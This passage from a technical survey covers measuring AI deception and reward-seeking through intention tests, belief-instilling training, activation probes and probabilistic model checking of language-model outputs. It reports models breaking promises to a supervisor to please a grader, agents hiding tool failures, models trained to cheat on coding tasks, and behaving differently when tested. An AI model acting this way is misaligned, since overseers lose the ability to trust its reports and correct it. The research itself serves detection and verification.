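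Whether the assistant overlooked the error or wanted to mislead its manager is a question about intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says that an agent intends an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would not want to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. Destroying the car is a side effect, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

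Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition that does not require knowing the agent's goals. The experimenter fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the original definition if the agent chooses the best policy under every intervention and switches policy only when it gains from switching. It is uncertain whether language models come close enough to meeting these conditions.

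To apply the test to the failed booking, suppose that two assistants sometimes report "booked" after an error. One does so to get a good rating from the manager, while the other has a habit of ending tasks with a message of success. The probabilities of a false report after an error might be:

| Situation | Assistant that wants a good rating | Assistant with a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.30 | 0.30 |
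| The assistant learns that it will get the top rating whatever it reports | 0.02 | 0.30 |

If the two assistants also behave alike in every other ordinary situation, we can tell them apart only by changing the incentive, not by collecting more data from ordinary use.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that this problem also arises for beliefs. In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and observers know how often each treatment works, both overall and at each level of blood pressure. Two causal models fit this data. In both, A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%, so the AI would choose A. Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. In one model, A works for 80% of these patients and B for 20%. In the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%. The AI's choice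 for these patients depends on which model it has learnt, and observers cannot tell which from its earlier behaviour.

The data still limit A's advantage for the new patients, which lies between −40 and +80 percentage points in any model that fits them. That range is too wide to predict the AI's choice, but in other cases the same method rules out some choices.

The limit applies only to passive observation. An experimenter can present the AI with patients whose blood pressure is fixed and see which treatment it chooses. On the behavioural view of intention, such counterfactual runs are sufficient evidence. On the opposing view, researchers must also examine a model's internal states, because they cannot run every relevant counterfactual and the model may detect that it is being tested.

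Some researchers define deception without referring to intention. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calls a signal deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, and the receiver's reasonable response to that belief benefits or could benefit the sender. This definition avoids the question of what a model wants, but it still depends on a counterfactual, because showing that the signal caused the belief requires knowing what the receiver would have believed without it. It also still refers to the sender's belief.

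Ward and colleagues tried their behavioural test on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. By the test, it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another conversation, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, but stopped when the user mentioned a banana first and went on hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead.

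The test can mislead. In another example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 realise what the instructions were for, or may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. In either case, the intervention did more than fix the outcome. The demonstrations also compare individual responses, and comparing distributions of responses would be more reliable.

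### Changing what a model believes

A more recent experiment changed a model's beliefs through training and compared hundreds of runs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, and in more detail in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may therefore learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, even if its developers want something else. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves the same as one that aims to do what they want.

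To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers used training documents instead of a prompt because the model might have disbelieved claims in a prompt or recognised a test. They gave the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because, in early experiments, models trained on documents about one authority's preference tended to attribute it to other authorities too.

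Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed for a coding task. The researchers tested two snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, with about 300 runs per condition:

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
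| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The result fits the trace framework if we treat the choice of documents as the system's initial input. The requirement that honesty not depend on what the grader rewards is then a form of noninterference. The total variation distance between the two conditions, for the choice between keeping and breaking the promise, is 0.16 for the early snapshot and 0.78 for the late one.

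To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version had been trained to please, but on three of four sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users sided slightly more with the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On short Python tasks, this training increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

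The experiment provides evidence that the grader's approval was one of the late snapshot's reasons for breaking its promise. It does not show that approval was the only reason, because the documents changed the leadership's preferences as well as the grader's. The measure also does not cover whether the supervisor came to hold a false belief, which Ward's definition of deception requires. Training on the documents may also have had side effects. Both sets reduced the early snapshot's promise-breaking well below its original level, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general. If the method finds no effect in a new model, the grader's approval may not affect that model's behavior, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs.

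### Reading internal states

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes to detect lies from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They used 163,016 transcripts for training, about half of which contained a statement that contradicted something established earlier in the same transcript. They then tested whether the probes could also detect lies that the transcript does not reveal.

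In one test, two models denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor that saw only the text would have had almost no basis for telling the lies from the honest denials. The best probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

Those error rates could still produce mostly false alarms in practice. If 1% of 10,000 denials were lies, the probe would catch 94 of the 100 lies but also flag 297 honest denials, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

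A probe judges one run at a time, like the per-trace monitors discussed earlier. It can do better than they do because it has access to the activations and because researchers have trained it on many labelled runs. Hollinsworth and colleagues try to detect only statements that the model believes are false, not intentions to deceive or true statements that mislead.

A probe can also detect warning signs before a false report. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it could not complete properly, for example because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. The agent was not told to deceive, but it sometimes hid the problem instead of admitting it. Their detector predicted which it would do with a balanced accuracy of 83.2% (the average of its accuracy on honest runs and on deceptive runs), using internal states that excluded the last seven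 steps before the agent's behaviour revealed the answer.

Li and colleagues then shifted the agent's activations towards those typical of honest runs whenever the detector predicted deception. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest. But of the 48 honest runs flagged by mistake, 13 became deceptive. The intervention shows that changing these activations affects behaviour, but not that they represent an intention to deceive. Li and colleagues caution that their labels describe only what the agent did.

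Detectors that work on one kind of lie can fail on another. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector that separated truthful answers almost perfectly from lies a model told on instruction, but barely separated truthful answers from lies the model told spontaneously. The combined score across both kinds of lie did not show this weakness.

Measuring such failures requires examples that researchers can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers have too few of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues could label the denials in their hidden-goal test because they knew which model had the goal. If a model has acquired a goal that nobody intended, its developers lack that knowledge and would have to find out what the model believes by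 other means, such as comparing its answers with and without an incentive to lie.

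## Logics and algorithms for comparing probabilities across runs

Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability of an event from a mathematical model of a system, without running the system. The simplest such model is a Markov chain, which has a finite set of states, a fixed probability for each move between states, and labels that record facts about a state, such as "slot 10 offered". The results apply to a real agent only if the chain describes it accurately, and building such a chain from a language model is a separate problem.

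### The probability of reaching a state

Suppose the scheduling assistant may re-read the calendar before it makes an offer. Its Markov chain could have four states: meeting, interview, slot 10 and slot 11. A run starts in meeting or interview, and once it reaches slot 10 or slot 11, it stays there.

| Current state | Moves to slot 10 | Moves to slot 11 | Re-reads the calendar and stays |
|---|---|---|---|
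| Meeting | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Interview | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Let m be the probability of eventually reaching slot 10 from "meeting", and i the probability from "interview". Each is a weighted average over the possible next states, with slot 10 counting as 1 and slot 11 as 0:

m = 0.72 × 1 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.2 × m

i = 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × i

The solutions are m = 0.9 and i = 0.6, the probabilities used throughout. The program has to set the value of slot 11 to 0 in advance, because the only move from slot 11 leads back to itself, so its equation would be x = x, which every number satisfies. Model checkers therefore begin by finding all the states that cannot reach the target.

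A program can also work backwards from the target. It gives slot 10 the value 1 and every other state 0, then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the weighted average of its successors' values. For "meeting" this gives 0.72, 0.864 and 0.8928 in the first three rounds, and for "interview" 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525. The value after k rounds is the probability of reaching slot 10 within k steps, so the same calculation can be used to check deadlines.

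Requirements on these probabilities can be written in PCTL, a logic that Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994. Its formulas combine labels with operators such as "next", "until" and "eventually" (written ◇). The formula P≥0.7(◇ slot10) is true in a state if the probability of eventually reaching slot 10 from there is at least 0.7, so it holds for "meeting" and fails for "interview". PRISM and Storm are established tools for checking such formulas. PCTL formulas compare each probability with a fixed number, so they can require that at most one run in 1,000 produces harmful output, but they can't compare the probabilities from two starting states.

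### Formulas that compare starting states

HyperLTL makes comparisons between runs, but without probabilities. It extends LTL, a logic for single traces, with the quantifiers "for all traces" and "there is a trace". In HyperLTL, observational determinism for the assistant is:

∀π. ∀π′. view(π) = view(π′) → □(offer(π) = offer(π′))

Here π and π′ are traces, view is the authorised view, and □ means "at every step". As before, an assistant that tosses a coin to choose between two free slots fails.

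HyperPCTL, which Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour designed for Markov chains, quantifies over starting states instead of traces. A formula can add, subtract and multiply the probabilities that result from different starting states, and compare the results. The following formula limits the assistant's leak to a difference of 0.05:

∀s. ∀s′. (start(s) ∧ start(s′) ∧ view(s) = view(s′)) → P(◇ slot10(s)) − P(◇ slot10(s′)) ≤ 0.05

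The expression slot10(s) refers to a copy of the chain that started in s. The formula needs no absolute value, because the quantifiers cover each pair in both orders. "Meeting" and "interview" have the same authorised view, because the same slots are free in both. With s = meeting and s′ = interview, the difference is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the leaking assistant fails. The assistant that ignores the reason passes, with a difference of 0.75 − 0.75 = 0.

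The result depends on which events the analyst includes. If the colleague can tell from the delay whether the assistant re-read the calendar, the probability that the assistant offers slot 10 immediately also matters. It is 0.72 for a meeting and 0.3 for an interview, a difference of 0.42. Replacing "eventually" with "next" in the formula reveals this larger leak.

Checking each offer separately can also miss a leak that is spread over many offers. To limit the total variation distance instead, the formula must compare groups of slots as well, and 20 free slots form about a million groups.

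HyperPCTL can express limits on ratios, as in differential privacy, because it includes multiplication. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour give the example of a survey about embarrassing behaviour. Each participant tosses a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. The probability of answering "yes" is 0.75 if that answer is true and 0.25 if it is false, so the survey keeps the ratio within a limit of 3. The leaking assistant exceeds this limit because slot 11 is four times as likely for an interview.

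For tests and real use, the chain needs a starting state for each combination of setting and task:

∀s. ∀s′. (test(s) ∧ deployed(s′) ∧ task(s) = task(s′)) → −0.05 ≤ P(◇ slot10(s)) − P(◇ slot10(s′)) ≤ 0.05

The task includes the hidden reason. This formula needs both limits because s is always the test. The assistant that behaves well only in tests fails it twice, with a difference of 0.75 − 0.9 = −0.15 for meetings and 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15 for interviews.

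### The algorithm and the cost of quantifiers

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour check a formula with n quantified states in three steps:

1. Build the self-composition of the chain, with n independent copies. The probability of a combined move is the product of the separate probabilities.
2. Work through the formula from the inside out, marking the combined states where each part is true. Linear equations like those above supply the probabilities.
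3. Evaluate each quantifier by trying every possible state for that copy.

For a fixed formula, the running time is polynomial in the size of the chain. The memory needed grows exponentially with the number of quantifiers, because each one adds a copy of the chain.

Some of this difficulty is probably unavoidable. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard in the number of quantifiers, so computer scientists do not expect an efficient general algorithm. Their proof uses a chain with two states, each leading only to itself. Choosing a state for each quantifier amounts to choosing "true" or "false" for a variable, so a general HyperPCTL checker could solve any logical puzzle made of such variables and the words "for all" and "there is".

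The limit on the assistant's leak is much easier to check. Its two probabilities come from separate runs, so a program can calculate the probability of slot 10 from each starting state in the original chain and compare the results. If 1,000 calendars share an authorised view, the program only has to compare the highest and lowest of their 1,000 probabilities, rather than all 499,500 pairs.

Formulas that compare the copies at every step require the combined chain. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour express probabilistic noninterference by requiring that, at every step, both copies have the same probability of moving next to a state with the visible label. Taken literally, this is too strict, because one copy may offer slot 10 and the other slot 11 even when the assistant ignores the reason. Their next steps are then certain to differ, and the formula fails. An analyst can avoid this by comparing the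 copies only until they first look different to the observer.

### Users and attackers who make choices

Unlike a Markov chain, a Markov decision process can represent a user whose behaviour the analyst cannot predict, because it offers a choice of actions in some states, each with its own probabilities for the next state. Whoever makes these choices is called the scheduler. In the assistant example, the scheduler is the colleague asking for a meeting.

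Suppose the colleague can make a plain request or ask for the earliest free slot. A plain request leads to slot 10 with probability 0.9 for a meeting and 0.6 for an interview. A request for the earliest slot always leads to slot 10. The assistant therefore leaks only to colleagues who make a plain request, so a formula has to specify whether it covers every scheduler or only some.

Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*, added quantifiers over schedulers to HyperPCTL. They proved that when schedulers may use memory and randomness, checking whether a model satisfies a formula is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model and formula. The proof uses machines that read an infinite sequence of letters and move randomly between states. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether some sequence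 gives it a positive probability of visiting certain marked states infinitely often. A HyperPCTL formula can express this question by treating the scheduler as the source of the letters and requiring it to choose the same letters regardless of the machine's random moves.

The problem becomes decidable if schedulers are memoryless and deterministic, which means they always take the same action in the same state. A finite model has finitely many such schedulers, so a program can try them all. With a single "there is a scheduler" quantifier, the problem is NP-complete in the number of states, so large models can still take too long to check. Ábrahám and colleagues translated the problem into constraints for a general-purpose solver. Their prototype took 43 minutes on a 112-state model of an encryption program with a three-bit key, and more than 16 hours on a 20-state model with many possible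 actions. HyperProb, a tool released in 2021, also uses a constraint solver.

PCTL does not need more general schedulers, because memoryless deterministic ones already achieve the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching a target, but comparisons between probabilities can depend on the values in between. Suppose a scheduler can either stay in a state or move to the target. If it always stays, it never reaches the target. If it has any fixed chance of moving at each step, it reaches the target eventually with probability 1. To reach the target with probability 0.5, it must toss a coin once, remember that it has done so, and stay forever if it lands tails.

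Real users and attackers have memory. A colleague who wants more evidence might ask exactly twice, which requires remembering whether they have already asked. If the leaking assistant chooses independently each time, it offers slot 10 twice with probability 0.81 for a meeting and 0.36 for an interview, so the difference grows from 0.3 to 0.45. Attackers can also base their next question on the last answer.

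An analyst can store the conversation in the model's state so that even a memoryless scheduler can react to it, but this makes the model much larger. If a colleague chooses between two requests in each of five rounds and sees one of two replies after each, there are 31 possible situations in which to choose, and therefore 2³¹ (about two billion) deterministic strategies.

### Users who do not know the secret

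Unlike a real colleague, schedulers in these models have access to the whole state, including the hidden reason. A scheduler can therefore create a difference that the assistant did not cause, by making a plain request when there is an interview and asking for the earliest slot when there is a meeting.

The logic PHL can exclude such schedulers. Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, developed it independently of the work on HyperPCTL with schedulers. HyperPCTL quantifies over schedulers and starting states, while PHL quantifies over schedulers and individual paths. The hidden reason can be one of the scheduler's choices, and a condition on paths can require the public choices to match:

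∀σ. ∀σ′. (∀π:σ. ∀π′:σ′. □(request(π) = request(π′))) → P(◇ slot10(σ)) − P(◇ slot10(σ′)) ≤ 0.05

Here σ and σ′ are schedulers, and π:σ is a path that can occur under σ. If both schedulers make plain requests but choose different reasons, the leaking assistant again shows a difference of 0.3, while the assistant that ignores the reason passes.

The condition requires every path under σ to contain the same requests as every path under σ′, whatever the assistant replies. The formula therefore covers only colleagues who follow a fixed script, and excludes one who asks again after being offered slot 11. A weaker condition, that the requests match until the replies differ, would include colleagues who react to the assistant. Dimitrova et al. use "until" conditions of this kind in other examples.

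Checking formulas of this shape is undecidable in general, so Dimitrova and colleagues provide two partial methods. To prove a formula, they replace the separate schedulers with a joint one whose choices can depend on every copy of the system. If the requirement holds for all joint schedulers, it holds for all separate ones. A failure is inconclusive, because a joint scheduler can make a request in one run depend on events in the other, which separate schedulers cannot do. To refute a formula, they search for deterministic schedulers with limited memory that violate it. This search is decidable for any fixed memory limit, but it can miss violations that need more memory.

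### Tractable comparisons

A more restricted kind of formula avoids undecidability while still allowing schedulers with memory and randomness. In *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025) study requirements that compare a weighted sum of probabilities with a number. Each is the probability of reaching some set of target states, and the starting states and schedulers can differ from one probability to another. A formula can use "for all schedulers" or "there are schedulers", but not both.

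Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Group together the probabilities that have the same starting state and the same scheduler.
2. For each group, extend the model so that it records which targets a run has reached, and award the corresponding weight the first time a run reaches each one. The expected total award equals the group's weighted sum.
3. Calculate the highest and lowest expected award for each group.
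4. Add up the highest values and the lowest values. By choosing at random between the best and worst schedulers, one can achieve every total in between, so comparing this range with the limit settles the question.

The groups are independent because a scheduler with memory can remember where it started and act accordingly. That makes the calculation easy, but it also gives the scheduler knowledge of the hidden reason. The effect shows up when the colleague has the two kinds of request described above:

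| Assistant | P(slot 10), plain request: meeting, interview | Largest difference, same request | Largest difference, any scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks the reason | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| Ignores the reason | 0.75, 0.75 | 0 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 |

The second assistant does not leak, but it fails a limit of 0.05 because the scheduler can choose a request to match the reason. A pass is reliable, since a requirement that holds for colleagues who know the secret also holds for those who don't. A failure needs further investigation because it may be a false alarm. If there are only a few possible requests, an analyst can remove the false alarm by fixing each request in turn and comparing the resulting Markov chains. Gerlach et al. leave to future work models in which schedulers see only part of the state.

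In the worst case, the problem is PSPACE-hard and the algorithm takes exponential time. The algorithm takes polynomial time if the number of different target sets is fixed, if runs stay in a target once they reach it, or if every probability has its own scheduler. The assistant's offers end the run, so its requirement can be checked in polynomial time. Some of these problems become harder when schedulers must be memoryless and deterministic. For example, deciding whether such a scheduler gives two targets exactly equal probabilities is NP-complete, because the program can no longer mix the best and worst schedulers to reach the value it needs.

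Gerlach and colleagues built their tool on Storm and ran it on one core of a laptop, with a limit of one hour:

| Model | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding a janitor on a 200 × 200 grid | 7,979,603 | 48 seconds |
| Encryption program with a 14-bit key | 1,425,379 | 490 seconds |
| Encryption program with a 16-bit key | 6,488,031 | Over an hour |
| Simulating a fair coin with 500 biased bits at a time | 249,503 | 1,358 seconds |
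| Program that checks a two-character password | 985,605 | Over an hour |

The number of states does not predict the running time well. The coin model has many loops, which slow the numerical approximation. For the encryption program, the tool spent almost all its time building the model. With a four-bit key, the model has 423 states. The tool took less than a second on it, and HyperProb took 51 minutes. With an eight-bit key (13,039 states), HyperProb ran out of memory. The two tools did not solve quite the same problem, because HyperProb considers only memoryless deterministic schedulers.

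An attacker who times the program should learn nothing about the key. Gerlach and colleagues tested only part of this requirement, comparing the encryption times of two keys at one possible value of the attacker's timer. That was enough to find a leak, but a proof of security would have to cover all 16,384 possible values of a 14-bit key.

The choice of schedulers can also change the answer. Their experiments on seven robot mazes checked whether one starting position gave at least as good a chance of reaching the goal as another, however the robot behaved. In four mazes, this was true for every memoryless deterministic scheduler but false for schedulers in general. A tool that considers only memoryless schedulers would have reported that the requirement holds in those mazes, although a robot with memory can violate it.

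*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler et al., 2026) extends the method to events that happen infinitely often and to several comparisons at once. One example is a ring of processes that pass tokens to their neighbours and merge any that meet. A faulty version, in which one process never passes its token on, still satisfies the standard check that only one token eventually remains. Comparing how likely each process is to hold a token infinitely often reveals the fault.

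Combining comparisons matters when a single scheduler has to satisfy all of them, such as when it represents a designer's remaining choices. Gerlach and colleagues tried to simulate a fair die with coins that land on one side with a probability between 0.59 and 0.61, where the designer can choose any probability in that range for each toss. The best choices keep the probabilities of the six faces within about 0.13 of each other with one standard procedure, and within about 0.15 with another. Such combinations can be hard to check. The problem is NP-complete if some comparisons require two values to be at least a certain distance apart, even when all the probabilities are for reaching the same set of states and runs never leave that set once they reach it.

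### Which alignment requirements fit

HyperPCTL is well suited to expressing the ban on covert leakage if the analyst can list the authorised views and the disclosures that matter. When the request is fixed, the check compares probabilities from one Markov chain. When users can choose what to ask, stating the ban precisely requires a logic like PHL, and the tractable methods test a stricter condition that harmless assistants may fail.

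Consistency can be expressed in the same way. Users may behave differently in tests and in real use, so the analyst must again hold their requests fixed to isolate the agent's own behaviour. The model must also describe how the agent behaves in real use, because an analyst who built the chain only from tests would be assuming the consistency that the check is supposed to establish.

Only parts of non-deception fit. A limit on how often the assistant falsely reports a booking is an ordinary PCTL formula. The rule against reporting success when the assistant's observations make it less than 5% likely is a comparison of two probabilities. For the case where the calendar tool has returned an error, it reads:

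P(◇(error ∧ reports success ∧ booked)) ≥ 0.05 × P(◇(error ∧ reports success))

Suppose the tool returns an error in 10% of runs, one in 10,000 errors follows a successful booking, and the assistant reports success after 30% of errors. The left side is 0.000003 and the right side is 0.0015, so the assistant breaks the rule. This formula is also of the tractable kind, because both probabilities have the same starting state and the inequality is a weighted sum.

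HyperPCTL can also relate what an assistant says about itself to how it behaves. A formula can allow the assistant to deny that the hidden reason influenced its offer only if the probabilities for different reasons are within 0.05 of each other. HyperPCTL can also express the behavioural test of intention if the model includes a starting state in which the assistant will get a top rating whatever it reports. A formula can then compare the probability of a false report with and without that guarantee.

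## Extracting checkable Markov chains from language models and agents

To compare the scheduling assistant's behaviour under two calendars, a model checker needs a Markov chain that describes the assistant. A language model already defines one. Each state is a prefix, which consists of the prompt followed by the tokens generated so far. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and adding a token leads to the state for the longer prefix. The next step depends only on the current state, as a Markov chain requires, because the state contains the whole text.

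The same chain can include tool replies if the analyst keeps the calendar fixed, because the reply to a calendar request is then known in advance and the software appends it with probability 1. When the model finishes its message, a program can label the text, for example as an offer of slot 10. The finished texts with that label have a total probability of 0.9 for an ordinary meeting and 0.6 for an interview.

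Every step makes the text longer, so the chain has no loops. A program can therefore calculate the probability of a label in a single pass from the finished texts back to the prompt.

The chain's size makes it hard to extract. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, far too many for any computer to list, but most of them have almost no probability. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) measured this on 153 prompts and found that, for Google's small Gemma models, the three most likely tokens together had an average probability of more than 90%. A program that keeps 90% of the probability at each step still has only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, left after 20 steps, so it has to track the probability it discards.

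### Keeping account of the discarded probability

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, build a partial chain in four steps:

1. **Expand:** Starting from the prompt, give every next token with a probability of at least 0.5% its own state. Repeat this from each new state.
2. **Discard:** Send everything else to sinks, which are states that a run never leaves. One sink collects the unlikely tokens, along with any path whose total probability has fallen below 1 in 10,000. Another collects texts that are still unfinished after 20 steps, and another those that break the output format.
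3. **Check:** Use the model checker PRISM to calculate the probability of each label and each sink.
4. **Refine:** Expand the discarded branches that a run is most likely to reach, then check again. Stop when the sink for unlikely text holds little enough probability or the computing budget runs out.

The program does not rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, so each path in the partial chain has the same probability as in the language model. Let φ be a property of finished texts, such as "offers slot 10", and let r be the total probability in the sinks. Spieker and colleagues prove that

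P_chain(φ) ≤ P_model(φ) ≤ P_chain(φ) + r

The lower bound holds because every path in the partial chain is also a path of the model. The upper bound covers the extreme case in which all the discarded texts would have had the property. In the opposite extreme, none of them would. The width of the interval is therefore exactly the discarded probability, and only further expansion can reduce it. (If no continuation can repair a format error, r can leave out the sink for such errors.)

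Suppose the partial chain for an ordinary meeting gives slot 10 a probability of 0.88 and slot 11 a probability of 0.07, with 0.05 in the sinks. The true probability of slot 10 then lies between 0.88 and 0.93. If the chain for an interview gives the same slots probabilities of 0.57 and 0.37, with 0.06 in the sinks, the interval for slot 10 is 0.57 to 0.63.

A positive result for a violation proves that the model can produce it, but a zero does not rule it out, as Spieker and colleagues warn. Even if no finished text in the first chain mentions a confidential interview, the probability of such a message could be anywhere from 0 to 0.05. To certify a limit of one violation in 1,000 runs, the program would have to reduce the discarded probability to 0.001 or less.

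The interval applies to one prompt at one temperature. Changing either produces a different chain, and the analyst has to start again.

### A planning model and a molecule generator

Spieker and colleagues first tested the method on a small model that plans how to manufacture a part. The model takes a description of the part's six features and outputs a sequence of operations such as milling and grinding. It has a vocabulary of 53 tokens, and only 7,840 descriptions are possible. The model has eight versions, trained on between 1% and 70% of the data. The researchers built 37,554 chains, one for every test part, and ran 262,878 checks on a laptop.

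One requirement was that a plan should contain a single shaping operation, followed by any operations that remove material, followed by any finishing operations:

| Share of data used for training | Plans correct under greedy decoding | Average states per chain | Average probability of a finished plan | Parts certified to follow the order with probability at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 934 | 0.128 | 0% |
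| 10% | 99.7% | 16 | 0.845 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 16 | 0.907 | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 16 | 0.949 | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 18 | 0.974 | 100% |

Accuracy does not distinguish the last three versions, but in the chains, the version trained on 15% of the data spreads much more of its probability over unlikely plans. In the last column, from 10% upwards, every part that missed the threshold missed it because too much probability had gone to the sinks. No finished plan in any of these chains broke the order. The version trained on 10% of the data may therefore meet the requirement for far more than 25.2% of parts, but the method could not establish this.

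Refinement helped only moderately. After five rounds on 50 parts for each version, the median probability in the sink for unlikely text fell from 0.163 to 0.120 for the version trained on 10% of the data, but only from 0.929 to 0.919 for the one trained on 1%. Lowering the token threshold also had limited effect. For the version trained on 70%, about 1.9% of the probability stayed in the sink even at a threshold of 0.01%. Spieker and colleagues attribute this remainder to valid alternative plans that are each very unlikely, although the sink does not record the plans themselves.

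The method can also find a concrete violation by searching the chain for the most probable path that breaks a rule. In one case, the version trained on 1% of the data started a plan with a grinding operation that belongs at the end. Greedy decoding would never produce this plan, but its probability was 0.0035, so sampling would produce it about once in 290 runs.

The second case study used a molecule generator with 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. The generator completes descriptions of molecules in a standard text notation. The chains for 200 short opening fragments had 13,150 states on average and 37,397 at most. On average, each chain took eight minutes to extract and 43 seconds to check. The chemistry program RDKit labelled each finished text as a valid or invalid molecule.

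For 90 of the fragments, the chain contained at least one valid molecule. In these chains, the average probability of finishing a text was 0.248, but the average probability of producing a valid molecule was only 0.084, so about two-thirds of the probability of finishing belonged to invalid molecules. Checking only whether the model finished its text would not have revealed this.

Spieker and colleagues' theorem does not support their claim that the model never produces a valid molecule for the other 110 fragments, because the chains leave out too much. Even for the 90 more successful fragments, about 75% of the probability went to the sinks, so the certified interval for the probability of a valid molecule runs, on average, from 0.084 to 0.836.

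### Larger models and short answers

Gross and colleagues (2025) had already applied model checking to general-purpose language models with up to 7 billion parameters. At each step, their tool keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold or their number reaches a maximum. It assigns the remaining probability to a terminal state.

One experiment counted male and female terms in the five tokens that followed "The player won because". At each step, the tool kept enough tokens to cover 80% of the probability, up to a limit of 15. The chain for the model Mistral-7B had about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check. It gave a probability of 0.0365 for text leaning towards male terms, while a similar chain gave 0.0030 for female terms. These figures are exact for the reduced chains but only lower bounds for Mistral, because keeping 80%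 at each of five steps guarantees only 33% of the total probability, and less if the tool reaches the 15-token limit before covering 80%.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (*Refusal Is Not Robustness*, 2026) used the same kind of chain to measure how much harmful text a model can still generate when it refuses a request. They gave 100 harmful requests to four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The chains covered the first eight tokens of each answer and kept at most two candidate tokens per step. Qwen2.5-7B then labelled each resulting text as harmful or safe.

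Under greedy decoding, none of the four models gave a harmful answer. The probability of a harmful continuation nevertheless differed by a factor of about 100:

| Model | Harmful answers, greedy decoding | Probability of a harmful continuation in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 |

The comparison is informative, but its numbers depend on labels that one of the four tested models assigned after seeing only the first eight tokens of each answer. Kapoor and colleagues therefore checked the measure against full answers. They sampled 100 answers for each of 540 prompts per model and had a different classifier judge them. Prompts with a higher probability in the chain tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. This supports using the measure to rank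 prompts, but not treating 0.004 as the true rate of harm. The numbers also depend on how much probability the chain discards. If it kept 99% at every step, it would retain at least 92% over eight steps, but the two-token limit can remove much more.

A program can expand the branches in any order, because the bounds hold wherever it stops. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this freedom to search for harmful text, guided by patterns in the model's internal states. The search has no guarantee, but every harmful text it finds raises a valid lower bound on harm. This bound can show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe.

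Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) calculate both bounds in *BEAVER*. Their program always expands the most probable unfinished text. They prove that no other order needs fewer runs of the model to resolve every text above a given probability. They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and limited answers to 16 or 32 tokens. Each prompt took about two minutes on the two tasks with the 32-token limit.

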